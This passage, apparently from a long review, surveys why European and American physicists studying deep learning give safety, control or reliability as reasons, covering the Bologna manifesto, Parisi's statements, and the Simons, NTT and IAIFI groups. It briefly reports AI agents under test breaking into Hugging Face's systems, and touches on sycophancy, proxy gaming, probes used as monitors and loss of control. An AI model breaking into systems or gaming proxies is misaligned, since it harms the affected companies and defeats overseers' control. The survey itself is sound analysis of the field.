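That last point favors testing, but a model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. In 2015 Rich Caruana and co-workers described models that predicted well which pneumonia patients were likely to die, yet rated patients with asthma as low-risk. More of those patients had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The pattern was real, so tests on past records would have confirmed it, but a hospital that used the prediction to send asthma patients home could have killed some of them.

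This case is a good argument for understanding what a model has learned, which a learning curve does not show. In the terms of the solvable models, the hospital's records were the teacher, and the model learned them correctly. To find the danger, someone had to look at what this particular model had learned and know how hospitals treat asthma. A general theory could help if it showed which kinds of features networks prefer. The success of so many different networks suggests that some common explanation exists, but the linear student is too simple to provide it.

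Durán and Jongsma add that even a justified belief in a result doesn't justify acting on it. A physician still has to decide what is desirable for the patient. An average error of 0.025 might be harmless if it comes from small errors for many people, and unacceptable if it comes from an error of 25 for one patient in a thousand.

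## Manifestos and open letters signed by the same researchers

Some physicists who study solvable models have publicly called for research on whether AI systems do what people want. A solvable model can't show this, because its teacher is right by definition. The most detailed appeal, *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* by Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, proposes a European research center with "safety and ethics at its core".

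Pierluigi Contucci, a mathematical physicist at the University of Bologna, and the spin-glass theorist Giorgio Parisi proposed the manifesto on October 9, 2025, at a round table on European science policy in Bologna. The round table followed a workshop called "Hard Sciences for AI". The university credits the round table's funding to a grant for research on Boltzmann machines, which are neural networks whose units behave like interacting spins at some temperature.

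### The reasons in the manifesto

The twelve principles begin with basic research. The signatories want to understand how AI works because they expect this to enable innovation, as thermodynamics did for the steam engine. Much of the rest concerns Europe's position. They write that Europe has to match the best work elsewhere "to stay economically and politically resilient if AI capabilities continue to grow". The center would attract leading researchers with long-term support and the freedom to pursue ambitious ideas. Its small and medium-sized teams would develop efficient models for fields in which Europe is strong, such as multilingual language technology, robotics, health care and climate modeling.

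Another reason is independence from companies. In the petition that introduces the manifesto, the promoters ask for a center free of "corporate or political agendas". The principles support this with open calls, rules on conflicts of interest, freedom to publish and several sources of funding. Companies could still take part through a technology hub, which would run joint projects with them, help start-ups grow and keep larger firms from buying the start-ups too early.

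The signatories devote one principle to energy. They want research on energy efficiency because of AI's effect on the environment, and hope for language models that need less data and computing power.

The introduction and four of the principles deal with safety. The center would study the risks of AI and ways to reduce them, develop common standards for evaluating risk, and favor open-source development only when it doesn't endanger the public. One suggested topic is how to design AI that won't harm people, "either because of user instructions or of its own accord". The first kind of harm is misuse, and the second happens when developers fail to align an AI system or people lose control of it.

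This counts as a stated reason from risk and alignment, because the signatories name the harm and want research to prevent it. But it is a reason for the center, not for the statistical physics of learning, which they don't mention. They want scientists from several disciplines to work with software developers and builders of large systems, but they don't say which of them would work out how to make AI harmless. They also give a commercial reason for making AI trustworthy, which is that people won't adopt it otherwise.

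### The signatories

Many of the manifesto's 78 signatories belong to the program. They include Marc Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina of Bocconi University, Giulio Biroli and Bruno Loureiro of the École Normale Supérieure, Sebastian Goldt of SISSA, Jean Barbier of ICTP and Pierfrancesco Urbani of Saclay. Federica Gerace, a physicist in Bologna, signed it and helped organize the round table. Elena Agliari, Antoine Maillard, Valentina Ros and Matthieu Wyart also signed.

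Some of these researchers have given narrower reasons for their work. In his 2023 article on spin glass theory, Mézard gave reliability as a reason and didn't mention harm to people. Goldt's work on the hidden manifold model helps explain how the structure of data affects learning. Loureiro and his co-authors studied attacks on classifiers in the hope of guiding system design. That is closer to the manifesto's concerns, but the attacker in their model is a person and the classifier has no aims of its own.

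Mézard's signature is the most surprising, because he told an audience in Trieste in 2020 that researchers had made no progress toward general artificial intelligence. He may have changed his mind after ChatGPT, when he and Zecchina admitted that their predictions were probably wrong. He may also think that a system can do harm on its own without being generally intelligent, or he may have signed mainly because he wants a public center for basic research.

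The list also includes people from outside the program who have made AI risk a central concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, now warn about its dangers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded a center that works on keeping powerful AI beneficial to people. Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, also signed, although he has long dismissed fears that AI will escape human control. Michael Bronstein, who signed a call for independence from companies, gave Google's AI laboratory DeepMind as one of his affiliations.

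Lenka Zdeborová and Florent Krzakala are not among the 78. Their views can't be inferred from this, since the promoters may not have asked them, and anyone could sign the online petition later. The list also omits the computer scientists Nuria Oliver and Bernhard Schölkopf, whom Unibo Magazine, the university's own publication, names as contributors to the manifesto.

### Two versions of the text

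The University of Bologna published an Italian version of the manifesto, *Verso un Centro Europeo di Ricerca sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*. It has the same twelve principles in the same order. Most sentences correspond closely to those in the English petition, and nearly all the differences concern safety.

| Subject | Italian version | English version |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the center | Solid theoretical foundations | Theoretical depth, with safety and ethics at the core |
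| Aim of basic research | To understand AI's mechanisms, limits and potential | To understand AI's mechanisms, potential and risks, and how to reduce the risks |
| Suggested topics | Systems that reason or improve themselves, models that represent the world, language models that need less data and computing | The same, and AI that won't harm people |
| Evaluation | Shared standards | Shared standards for capability and risk |
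| Open-source development | A priority | A priority when it doesn't endanger the public |
| Consequences to anticipate | Social, economic and cultural | Social, economic, cultural and security |

Somebody therefore revised the text with safety in mind, or removed the safety wording from the Italian version. Revision seems more likely. In its announcement, *Conference Towards a European Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Bologna promised a proposal with a strong emphasis on theoretical foundations and didn't mention safety. In the university magazine's summary, Contucci puts energy efficiency, open models and ethical reflection at the heart of the center's mission. The summary doesn't mention the risks of AI or list Hinton, Bengio or Russell among the contributors. Tremolada's newspaper report, *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence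 look like?*, links to a document with the same title as the Italian version. It names LeCun, Schölkopf, Mézard and the mathematician Cédric Villani as signatories, but not Hinton, Bengio or Russell, the three best known for their warnings about AI.

These clues suggest, but don't prove, that the safety wording was added when Hinton, Bengio and Russell joined. Neither version identifies who wrote which sentence. The petition's date doesn't help either. According to its page, it was created on October 3, 2025, six days before the round table. But the introduction describes the round table as a past event, so the promoters must have edited the page later.

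The wording may be modeled on an appeal that followed a meeting in the Vatican in September 2025. The Italian text, *Fraternità nell'era dell'IA* (2025), demands that developers design AI with safety, transparency and ethics at the center. An online copy of the English text, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell among the drafters. Many documents on AI contain similar phrases, though, so the resemblance is weak evidence. According to *L'intelligenza artificiale, Giorgio Parisi e la rottura della simmetria*, Il Bo Live's review of his 2026 book on physics and AI, Parisi couldn't attend the meeting but endorses the appeal in an appendix, so he probably wouldn't have objected to the new wording.

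### Parisi's reasons and the Lincei debate

Parisi had argued for such a center before the manifesto existed. In February 2025 he told an audience at the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences, that the theory behind deep networks was thin. The ANSA news agency's *Parisi, più sistemi di IA contro il rischio di monopoli* (2025) reports his complaint that nobody could check when an AI system was wrong or which sources it had used. Someone who searches the web for vaccines can tell a scientific site from a conspiracy site and choose between them, but a chatbot gives a single answer. If everyone used the same chatbot, one company would have a monopoly on knowledge. Parisi therefore wanted many models that could be compared with one another, and a public center modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to guarantee this variety.

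The academy debated the center on February 26, 2026. The program, Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *Un centro europeo per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), lists Contucci, Mézard and Parisi on the panel, along with the particle physicist Luciano Maiani and the computer scientist Stefano Leonardi. In the academy's later account, *L'Accademia dei Lincei e il Ministero dell'Università e della Ricerca promuovono un polo d'eccellenza europeo*, Parisi says that AI research has moved from public institutions to companies, and that this has reduced democratic oversight of information and data. He also wants researchers to improve today's models by studying the mechanisms of the human brain.

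Parisi is concerned that citizens can't influence the companies that manage their information, so "oversight" here means something different from control of AI systems. A company could keep its models perfectly obedient and still raise this concern. The academy wants a public center to provide open databases and code, which would make it easier to see what a model had learned from but wouldn't by themselves give anyone the means to stop the model.

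Other speakers were more concerned with Europe's economic and political position. In Giornale di Brescia's *L'Italia favorevole al progetto del centro europeo sull'Ia*, the academy's president, Roberto Antonelli, warns that Europe and its citizens will become marginal unless Europe develops its own program. Parisi calls public research without secrecy the only way to advance quickly without risking monopolies.

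According to *Il Bo Live*, Parisi argues more directly in his 2026 book that public research protects against harm. He discusses drones and robots that kill, and argues that the less industrial or military secrecy surrounds AI, the easier it will be for countries to reach agreements. This is plausible, because governments find it hard to regulate systems they can't inspect. But open publication of military research could also help other countries build the same weapons.

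The book covers many other problems, including invented answers from chatbots, people who turn to AI for psychological advice without supervision, unemployment, and a shortage of good texts written by humans. Parisi regards the invented answers as a technical problem and expects engineers to reduce them. He sees no solution yet for the others.

He came closer to giving risk as a reason for research in a 2026 interview with the news agency Adnkronos. According to the summary in Adnkronos' *Scienza e Innovazione*, he sees AI as a complex system that can have unpredictable effects, and he recommends studying it in depth to understand how it works and learn to manage its risks. The summary doesn't quote him or specify the risks.

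Contucci gave other reasons when he presented the manifesto in Milan in June 2026. He told Adnkronos (*Tech, Contucci*, 2026) that basic research is necessary because nobody yet knows how and why AI works, and because Europe has to hold its own against the United States and China. The article quotes only a few sentences, so he may have discussed safety elsewhere in his talk.

### Red lines, Rome and Hopfield

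Parisi also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do or be used for. The organizers, including Russell's center in Berkeley, announced it on September 22, 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), describes dangers ranging from engineered pandemics and disinformation to the loss of human control over advanced systems. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and John Hopfield signed as well.

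The call is a much stronger statement about AI risk than anything in the physicists' reviews. The signatories warn that people will find it increasingly difficult to exert meaningful control "in the coming years". The organizers give examples of possible limits, such as a ban on letting AI systems make nuclear launch decisions, but they don't ask signatories to support any particular one. They also note that their explanations may not match every signatory's views. The signatories ask governments for a treaty with strong enforcement. They don't ask for a theory of learning, so by signing, Parisi gave no reason for doing physics.

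The Bologna manifesto also contains the phrase "moral red lines", in a sentence that mentions the harm AI might do of its own accord. The Italian version lacks the phrase. The Red Lines call preceded the manifesto by less than three weeks, and Parisi, Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both.

In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts met in the papal villas at Castel Gandolfo and adopted the Rome Declaration, on AI and nuclear weapons (full text in The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026). The participants call for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems, and for governments and companies to make it possible to slow the most advanced AI development in a coordinated way. It isn't clear whether Parisi took part. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, name only Juan Manuel Santos and Denis Mukwege among the signers. Clarke, in *Nobel Laureates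 Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), reports that more than 200 people attended, including physics laureates, but doesn't mention Parisi.

The declaration partly conflicts with the manifesto. The declaration says that nobody should start fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt them. The Bologna signatories name self-improving systems as a possible research topic for the new center. The center could follow both texts by studying such systems only under close supervision, but the manifesto does not require this.

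At the press conference in Rome, the Chicago astrophysicist Daniel Holz warned that AI is "a technology we do not understand" and is developing faster than people can comprehend. Holz, who doesn't belong to the program, treats this lack of understanding as a danger, which the program's reviews seldom do.

Among the people the program regards as founders, Hopfield provides the nearest precedent. In October 2024, just after he and Hinton had won the Nobel Prize in physics, he told an audience at Princeton that, as a physicist, he was unnerved by a technology he didn't understand well enough to know its limits. He argued that researchers needed to understand it. This is fully a reason from control, because he wants the theory in order to keep the technology within limits. However, he gave it in public remarks, long after the work that won him the prize.

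### Reactions since the summer of 2026

In June 2026 Parisi discussed the loss of control in an interview with Il Giornale, *L'Ia può favorire il controllo assoluto dell'informazione*. Asked what scientists think about AI, he began with the AI company Anthropic, which had appealed for a worldwide pause because of the risk of losing control. He wondered how people could keep control of AI. But his own example was about recipe websites, which would close if people asked chatbots how to cook. Future chatbots could then learn only from other chatbots, and eventually only a few companies would control information.

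In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI reported in August. By September, newspapers were full of arguments about the dangers of AI. Battifoglia, in *Parisi, sull'IA più che mai necessaria una ricerca pubblica*, calls the debate heated and confused, and reports that Parisi rules out the danger of AI models evolving without control. She doesn't mention the break-in, so he may not have been thinking of it, and she quotes no argument for his view. He worried more about unemployment, education and the possibility that AI models would one day manage the news. He also asked how young mathematicians will learn to solve hard problems if AI solves all the easy ones.

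He sounded less certain a month later, when he received an honorary degree in Turin. In ANSA's *Parisi, 'riportare nel pubblico ricerca e investimenti sull'IA'*, he says that until about ten years ago everyone knew what AI researchers were doing, because they worked in universities and public institutions, but that their work is now an industrial secret. He wants large public investments in Europe so that researchers can predict what may happen, "which we cannot do now", and says he would be worried if this failed. He thinks effective laws require knowledge of how the technology works, and that governments can't get it from consultants to private companies. He also thinks a slowdown would be useful only if the whole world took part, which he considers difficult during a trade war between the United States and China.

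These two statements are hard to reconcile. If nobody outside the companies can predict what will happen, an outsider can't easily rule out uncontrolled development. Parisi might reply that a model can't start to evolve independently, even if little is known about a company's plans. This distinction would make sense, but he would need evidence about the models, and by his own account much of it is secret. His argument for public research holds either way, because people need to know what the companies are building whether or not they fear a loss of control.

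On October 20 Parisi named five priorities for the center, which ANSA lists in *Parisi, cinque priorità per il centro europeo pubblico sull'IA*. Researchers should

- find out the limits of AI,
- establish criteria for judging its reliability,
- develop open models whose training others can reproduce,
- develop models that go beyond language, and
- make models that consume less.

The list is closer to the Italian version of the manifesto than to the English one. It includes limits and reliability, but not the design of AI that won't harm people.

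Parisi also doesn't expect companies to do this work. He argued that a company wants its product to work and sell, so only people with nothing to sell will ask why it works. He exaggerates, because a company whose product fails in expensive or embarrassing ways has a strong interest in finding out why. But it has less reason to publish what it finds, and no reason to publish an explanation that would mainly help its competitors.

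Parisi ended by demanding that identifiable and responsible people make the decisions that weigh on others' lives in courts and hospitals, at borders and in war. The Vatican appeal of 2025 contains nearly the same list of places where AI must not make decisions about life and death. For Parisi this is a rule about responsibility, which "is not delegated to an object". Governments could adopt such a rule without any theory of deep learning, but a judge who relies on a program's advice would still need to know when the program is wrong, and that requires the research on reliability that Parisi listed.

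These are Parisi's views, and they don't show what the other physicists who signed the manifesto thought about the events of the summer.

The center remained a proposal in October 2026. Italy's research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, had given it her full support at the Lincei debate and described a French-German project for advanced AI as the first step toward it. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Research, Italia nominates Bologna for 'Frontier AI' artificial intelligence research centre*, she offers Bologna as a main site for a European initiative to develop the most advanced models. This differs from the aim of the petition, whose promoters asked for a scientific and cultural initiative, not industrial infrastructure. In September, Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) still described Parisi's idea as one of several proposals in a debate among scientists.

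Tremolada had asked who would pay for such a center and which countries would give up some authority over their own research. The European Union is looking for operators for seven very large computing centers, with a deadline of November 12. Parisi accepts neither these plans nor the postponement of the EU's AI law as a substitute for research. In October he told the audience that "sheds full of processors are not science" and that Europe has rules and is beginning to get the infrastructure but lacks the scientific institution.

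## Mission statements of physics-of-AI institutes in the United States

Physicists in the United States already have organizations for studying how AI works, while the European center that Parisi wants is still a proposal. Three of the American organizations have published their reasons for studying it. Americans usually call the subject the physics of AI. It overlaps with the statistical physics program, but particle physicists, neuroscientists and psychologists also work on it.

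| Organization | Start | Leader | Funder | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), Boston area | August 2020 | Jesse Thaler, MIT (Mike Williams is interim director) | National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency | About $20 million for the first five years, about $25 million for the next five |
| Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group, Sunnyvale, California | April 2025 | Hidenori Tanaka | NTT, a Japanese telecommunications and IT company | No separate figure in the launch announcement |
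| Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, 12 universities | September 2025 | Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Simons Foundation, a private charity in New York | Up to $2 million a year for four years |

### The Simons Collaboration

The Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation writes on its website that AI may transform the economy, society and science, but that engineering is, "quite alarmingly", far ahead of scientific understanding. Its members want to learn how the structure of data, the architecture of networks and the dynamics of learning combine to produce AI's abilities "as well as its mysterious failures". Zdeborová named the same three ingredients in her 2020 comment. The members also hope to improve AI "in a principled manner".

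Huang and Deng describe the same gap between success and understanding without calling it alarming. The members don't say what they fear, who might suffer or which failures they mean. Under the rule used so far, their alarm is therefore not a stated reason from risk. A looser rule would count it, since people are seldom alarmed unless they think something could go badly wrong. The members' main reason is to explain how AI works, and the failures they mention add a weak reason from reliability.

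The word "alarmingly" is probably deliberate, because Ganguli used it again in the abstract of a 2026 talk. The Simons Foundation's launch announcement omits it, describing modern AI as a black box and the collaboration as a search for fundamental principles. Cengiz Pehlevan, a member at Harvard, also omits it from the summary on his group's page, *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*. The foundation supports such collaborations on "topics of fundamental scientific importance", so applicants had more to gain by promising basic science than by warning of danger.

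Individual members mostly give curiosity and efficiency as their reasons. Maissam Barkeshli, a theorist at the University of Maryland who studies how electrons organize themselves in materials, told UMD Physics that the field is about emergence, behavior that appears only at large scales. He also wants to know why the brain needs only about 20 watts while AI systems use far more energy for similar tasks. Brice Ménard of Johns Hopkins gives a reason closer to reliability. In OneNeuro Initiative's *Four Johns Hopkins scholars selected for Simons Foundation collaborations* (2025), he calls it critical to understand AI's "full potential and limitations" because people are deploying it everywhere.

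The collaboration held its annual meeting in New York on September 24 and 25, 2026. The Simons Foundation's program, *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation Annual Meeting*, describes the aim as a deeper understanding that leads to "better, more efficient, and more robust AI". None of the eight abstracts mentions alignment or the control of AI systems.

Even so, some of the research would interest people worried about AI risk. Andrew Saxe of University College London asks whether reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for success, can create new abilities or only strengthens those the model already has from its initial training on text. In his solvable model, it only strengthens them. But he also trained transformers in an artificial setting where he knew exactly what they had seen before, and they learned to combine several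 steps into one and solved problems that had been nearly impossible for them. If the same happens in large models, testing for dangerous abilities before reinforcement learning would not be enough. Saxe doesn't draw this conclusion in his abstract, where his stated concern is how to divide limited computing power between the stages of training.

Michael Douglas of Harvard studies how AI systems reason in mathematics. He reports solvable models in which longer reasoning can help, make no difference or hurt. He points out that a program that checks formal proofs provides "a perfect reward signal", since it accepts only correct proofs. This makes mathematics convenient for theorists, but it avoids the main difficulty of alignment, which is that nobody has a program that checks whether an AI system has done what people intend.

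Pehlevan's talk raises a problem for the collaboration's argument. He promised to show how theory makes training large systems more predictable and cheaper, and to report that companies have adopted these ideas. If they have, the physicists are speeding up the engineering that their website describes as alarmingly far ahead. They could answer that predictable training is also easier to study and correct, but they don't discuss the question in their published texts.

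### What Ganguli adds in his own name

In *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*, an interview with Stanford, his university, Ganguli sees a "fierce urgency" in understanding AI. He argues that universities have to do this research because companies concentrate on performance and have little reason to share what they learn. He says "walls of secrecy" are going up around the leading AI companies. Parisi makes the same complaint in Italy. Neither the collaboration's mission text nor the foundation's announcement mentions company secrecy.

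This reason for doing the research at universities would apply equally to computer scientists. Academia and industry also overlap within the collaboration. The Simons Foundation lists Yasaman Bahri, a member, at the University of Maryland, while the program of the 2026 meeting lists her at Google.

According to the article, the collaboration will share everything it finds. The English version of the Bologna manifesto is more cautious about open-source development. Openness helps outsiders check a theory, but a method for training models more cheaply also helps careless developers.

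Ganguli also adds a concern about human values. He compares training an AI system to raising a child and doubts that developers are instilling the same empathy and care for humanity. He says they try "a lot of ad hoc stuff" to give language models human values, and it isn't clear that they have found the best way. The article introduces this remark by explaining that researchers want to understand AI's strange mistakes for practical and ethical reasons. In that context, his doubt is an alignment reason for the research, and no other statement from the collaboration comes as close to giving one. However, a university press office arranged the quotations, so the writer may be partly responsible for linking his doubt to the research.

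The collaboration's research could help with this problem by making training easier to control. The article suggests that once scientists understand how data shape a network, they will find it easier to "control the process" by choosing the right data. Developers could then instill intended behavior more precisely, though they would still need data that express what people intend.

### NTT's group and the words trust, safety and control

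NTT Research, which NTT set up in Silicon Valley in 2019, uses the strongest language of the three organizations. On April 10, 2025, it announced a new group that would "enhance understanding, trust and control" of AI and promised "trust and safety outcomes" (NTT Research, 2025). The group came out of a laboratory that had first studied how neural networks work to build computers that use much less energy. According to the press release, trustworthiness and safety have since become critical to industrial applications and to the governance of AI adoption.

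These reasons concern reliability and, in the case of safety, risk, although the release names no particular danger. They also suit a company that sells IT services, because customers who distrust AI won't buy it. The word "control" appears in the highlights, but who would control what is not explained. Further down, the release mentions "controllable spaces", meaning artificial settings for experiments, and "data control". NTT Research's president, Kazu Gomi, considers it imperative to explore how AI makes people feel. The group also hopes to heal a "breach of trust" between AI and the people who operate it, though a company can make people feel better about a system without making it safer.

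Still, the group has published research that fits the announcement. One of its goals is to build ethics into AI from within instead of relying on "a patchwork of fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is additional training that adjusts a finished model's behavior. According to NTT Research's *NTT Scientists Present Breakthrough Research on AI Deep Learning at ICLR 2025* (2025), an earlier paper co-authored by the company's scientists showed that fine-tuning changes a model's capabilities only minimally. If that is generally true, a model fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests may still be able to fulfill them, which is a good technical reason to look for a deeper method.

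NTT Research's *NTT Scientists Contribute Fifteen Research Papers to NeurIPS 2025* (2025) lists two more projects that bear directly on safety. In one, Tanaka's group trained language models on artificial games to study how they become kind or sycophantic (prone to flattering users). In the other, the company's program with Harvard worked with LASR Labs, University College, the Goodfire company and others on probes, which are small programs that read a network's internal signals. NTT Research reports that the probes detect risky behavior with about a millionth of the computing that standard monitors need. With so little computing, an operator could check every conversation instead of a sample. A paper on "alignment" in the same list comes from a different NTT laboratory in Japan.

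Another paper on the list is relevant to interpretability. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to break a network's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at once, hoping that each feature corresponds to a concept. According to the paper, an autoencoder's design contains assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and these affect which concepts it can find. Durán and Jongsma's objection to explaining one opaque program with another applies here. A researcher who looks for a dangerous concept with the wrong autoencoder may find nothing and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't contain it.

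By July 2026, NTT Research was describing the group differently. In its announcement of new conference papers, *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently* (2026), Tanaka says the goal is to understand how intelligence works, and the description of the group mentions neither trust nor safety. Yet one of the papers, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), is about a possible means of control, in which a person changes a network's internal signals while it is running so that it behaves differently. The company presents the paper as a study of how AI systems form beliefs. Another paper examines how language models that debate one another can reach a biased consensus.

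NTT Research's web page *Physics of Artificial Intelligence Laboratories* calls trustworthiness and safety critical and names "an effective and trustworthy AI" as the goal. It also quotes Marie Curie's advice that people should understand things instead of fearing them.

The wording thus seems to depend on the occasion, while the research still includes topics relevant to safety. But most of this research consists of experiments on language models, and a psychologist or computer scientist could do much of it without spin glass theory. It shows that people who call their subject the physics of AI work on safety, but it is much weaker evidence that solvable models contribute to that work.

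### Better physics and better AI at the MIT-led institute

IAIFI exists to "advance physics knowledge and galvanize AI research innovation". Its mission statement mentions trust once, saying that trustworthy AI is as important for physics discovery as for other uses in society, and that IAIFI researchers therefore apply physics principles to make AI tools more robust. This reason concerns reliability and starts from the needs of physicists, since someone who uses a neural network to search for a new particle has to know that an apparent detection isn't an artifact of the network. The statement doesn't mention harm to people, misuse or the loss of control.

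When the NSF founded the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions in August 2020, NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan said that the awards would sustain "American leadership and competitiveness in AI". MIT News' *National Science Foundation announces MIT-led Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions* also quotes the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke only of two great mysteries, how the universe works and how intelligence works, and of using physics and AI to improve each other, so the announcement may not reflect his concerns about AI.

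IAIFI's researchers improve AI mainly by building knowledge from physics into it. Mike Williams gives the example of translational symmetry, the principle that the laws of nature are the same everywhere. Computer scientists greatly improved image recognition by building the same principle into neural networks, so that a network recognizes a cat wherever it appears in a picture.

Some of this work comes with guarantees that solvable models don't offer for real networks. Phiala Shanahan's group at MIT develops "provably exact" algorithms for nuclear physics. In one common approach, physicists need random samples of a system's possible states, and a neural network proposes them. The physicists accept or reject each proposal by comparing the state's probability under the laws of physics with its probability under the network. If the network is poor, most proposals are rejected and the calculation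 takes longer, but the final result isn't distorted. The method requires a formula for the right probabilities, which physicists have for these systems but hospitals don't have for diagnoses.

The institute has also contributed to interpretability. James Halverson and Fabian Ruehle of Northeastern University helped to develop networks based on a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, by which any continuous function of several variables can take the form

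*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( *φ*_q1(*x*₁) + … + *φ*_qn(*x*ₙ) )

where each *Φ* and each *φ* depends on only one number. In an ordinary network every connection has a single weight. In the new kind it has a curve, which a person can plot and sometimes recognize as a familiar function. Halverson told Northeastern Global News' *AI and physics have more in common than you might think* (2026) that the design is more interpretable than many others and has been useful in the mathematics of knots. The advantage probably shrinks with size, since nobody can look at billions of curves.

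In June 2026 the NSF renewed the institute for five years and raised its funding from $4 million to $4.98 million a year. In MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*, Thaler still describes it as a "two-way street" between better physics and better AI. The article announces more work on the "physics of AI", which includes using physical reasoning both to understand AI and to apply it, but does not cite safety as a reason for this work. The grant's abstract, National Science Foundation's *NSF AI Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI)*, repeats the clause about trustworthy AI, this time as a reason to pass the institute's technology on to other users.

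IAIFI's Ethical and Social Responsibility Committee advises on conduct and research ethics, "particularly in AI", and its past talks have covered the dangers of AI. A 2021 talk was about sources of harm in machine learning, and a 2022 talk was about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This is a central problem of alignment, because an AI system that pursues a proxy for what people want can score well on the proxy while serving people badly.

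In 2023, the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology also gave $20 million to start an institute devoted to trust, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS, 2025). This division of subjects among the NSF's institutes may partly explain why IAIFI does not mention safety.

### European members

Three of the Simons Collaboration's 17 principal investigators work in Europe: Lenka Zdeborová and Florent Krzakala at EPFL and Bernd Rosenow at Leipzig University. Papageorgiou also counts Matthieu Wyart as an EPFL professor, but the foundation lists him at Johns Hopkins. Wyart and Yann LeCun, another member, signed the Bologna manifesto, which supports research on making AI harmless. Their American collaboration does not include such research in its aims.

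IAIFI draws its members from universities in the Boston area. NTT Research lists EPFL among the institutions behind two of its 2025 papers but doesn't name the people involved. The American organizations are also connected. Halverson belongs to both IAIFI and the Simons Collaboration, and Tanaka is an affiliate of IAIFI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hidenori Tanaka*. When NTT Research launched Tanaka's group, it planned to work with Ganguli, who had already written several papers with him.

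In their published descriptions, none of the three organizations offers European members of the program money for work on alignment or control. The Simons grant is also modest. It provides $2 million a year for 17 investigators, or less than $120,000 each, which has to cover doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, travel and university overhead. A grant of this size is unlikely to determine the research of someone like Zdeborová.

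Her talk to the collaboration on November 11, 2025 shows how directly her earlier research continues there. In it she fills part of the gap in architecture that she described in 2021. For networks with two wide layers, she presents a formula for the lowest possible error in a special case, in which each hidden unit squares its input. With *m* such units, the output for an input *x* is

*f*(*x*) = (*w*₁ · *x*)² + (*w*₂ · *x*)² + … + (*w*ₘ · *x*)²

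Multiplying out the squares shows that the weights enter only through a symmetric *d* × *d* matrix, where *d* is the number of components in the input. The student therefore only has to recover this matrix from examples, a problem that physicists and statisticians had already studied as matrix denoising. The matrix has about *d*²/2 independent entries, or about 500,000 when *d* is 1,000, so the number of examples has to grow roughly with the square of *d* if there are many units. Zdeborová extends the method to simplified versions of attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate the words of a text to one another.

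The abstract covers test errors, the spread of the weights and the point at which a student can fit all its examples. The model also sets a clear limit on interpretability, which the abstract doesn't mention. Replacing two units with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ by units with weights (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/√2 and (*w*₁ − *w*₂)/√2 leaves the sum (*w*₁·*x*)² + (*w*₂·*x*)² unchanged for every input *x*. So although theorists can calculate the network's error exactly, no examples could show which unit does which job.

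## American position papers and a like-for-like comparison

Of the three American organizations, only NTT promises safety outright, and it doesn't explain how a theory of learning would provide it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) try to explain this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Their proposed theory, learning mechanics, would predict how a network's weights, internal signals and performance change during training. The fourteen authors work at American universities and institutes, including Berkeley, Harvard and Stanford, and most had recently finished their doctorates. The AI company Imbue paid for the retreat that led to the paper.

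### The reasons for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues give scientific, practical and safety-related reasons. The scientific reason is that large networks probably use principles of learning that nobody understands yet, and that these may also apply to the brain. Interest in the brain was also a main reason for physicists in the 1990s. The practical reason is that engineers could replace trial and error with reliable rules, get better performance from the same data and computing power, and spend less time adjusting settings.

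Simon and colleagues give the safety reason in one paragraph. They expect that governments will need to regulate increasingly powerful AI systems, and they write that "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe". A theory could identify the variables and mechanisms that matter in large models, which would help people oversee and control them. One way would be to support mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal mechanisms by which a trained network produces its outputs.

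Simon and colleagues offer the control of AI systems as a reason to develop a theory of learning, though they don't describe a particular accident, as Ariosto does with his car crash. Hopfield said something similar in public remarks in 2024, but Simon and colleagues make the case in a research paper, with an argument that readers can check.

### From a theory to a regulator

Simon and colleagues claim only that regulation is difficult without a clear description, and this seems right. Regulators do often manage without a full one. Drug agencies approve medicines on the evidence of trials, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. Durán and Jongsma want people to trust medical algorithms on similar grounds. But trials can miss failures. The linear student passed every practical test and still failed badly on one chosen input.

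It is less clear that learning mechanics can supply the variables a regulator needs. The best-understood ones describe training. An example is the sharpness of the loss, which measures how strongly it curves in its steepest direction. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½*λw*², where *w* is the distance from the minimum and *λ* is the sharpness. With learning rate *η*, one step of gradient descent changes *w* to

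*w*′ = (1 − *ηλ*) · *w*

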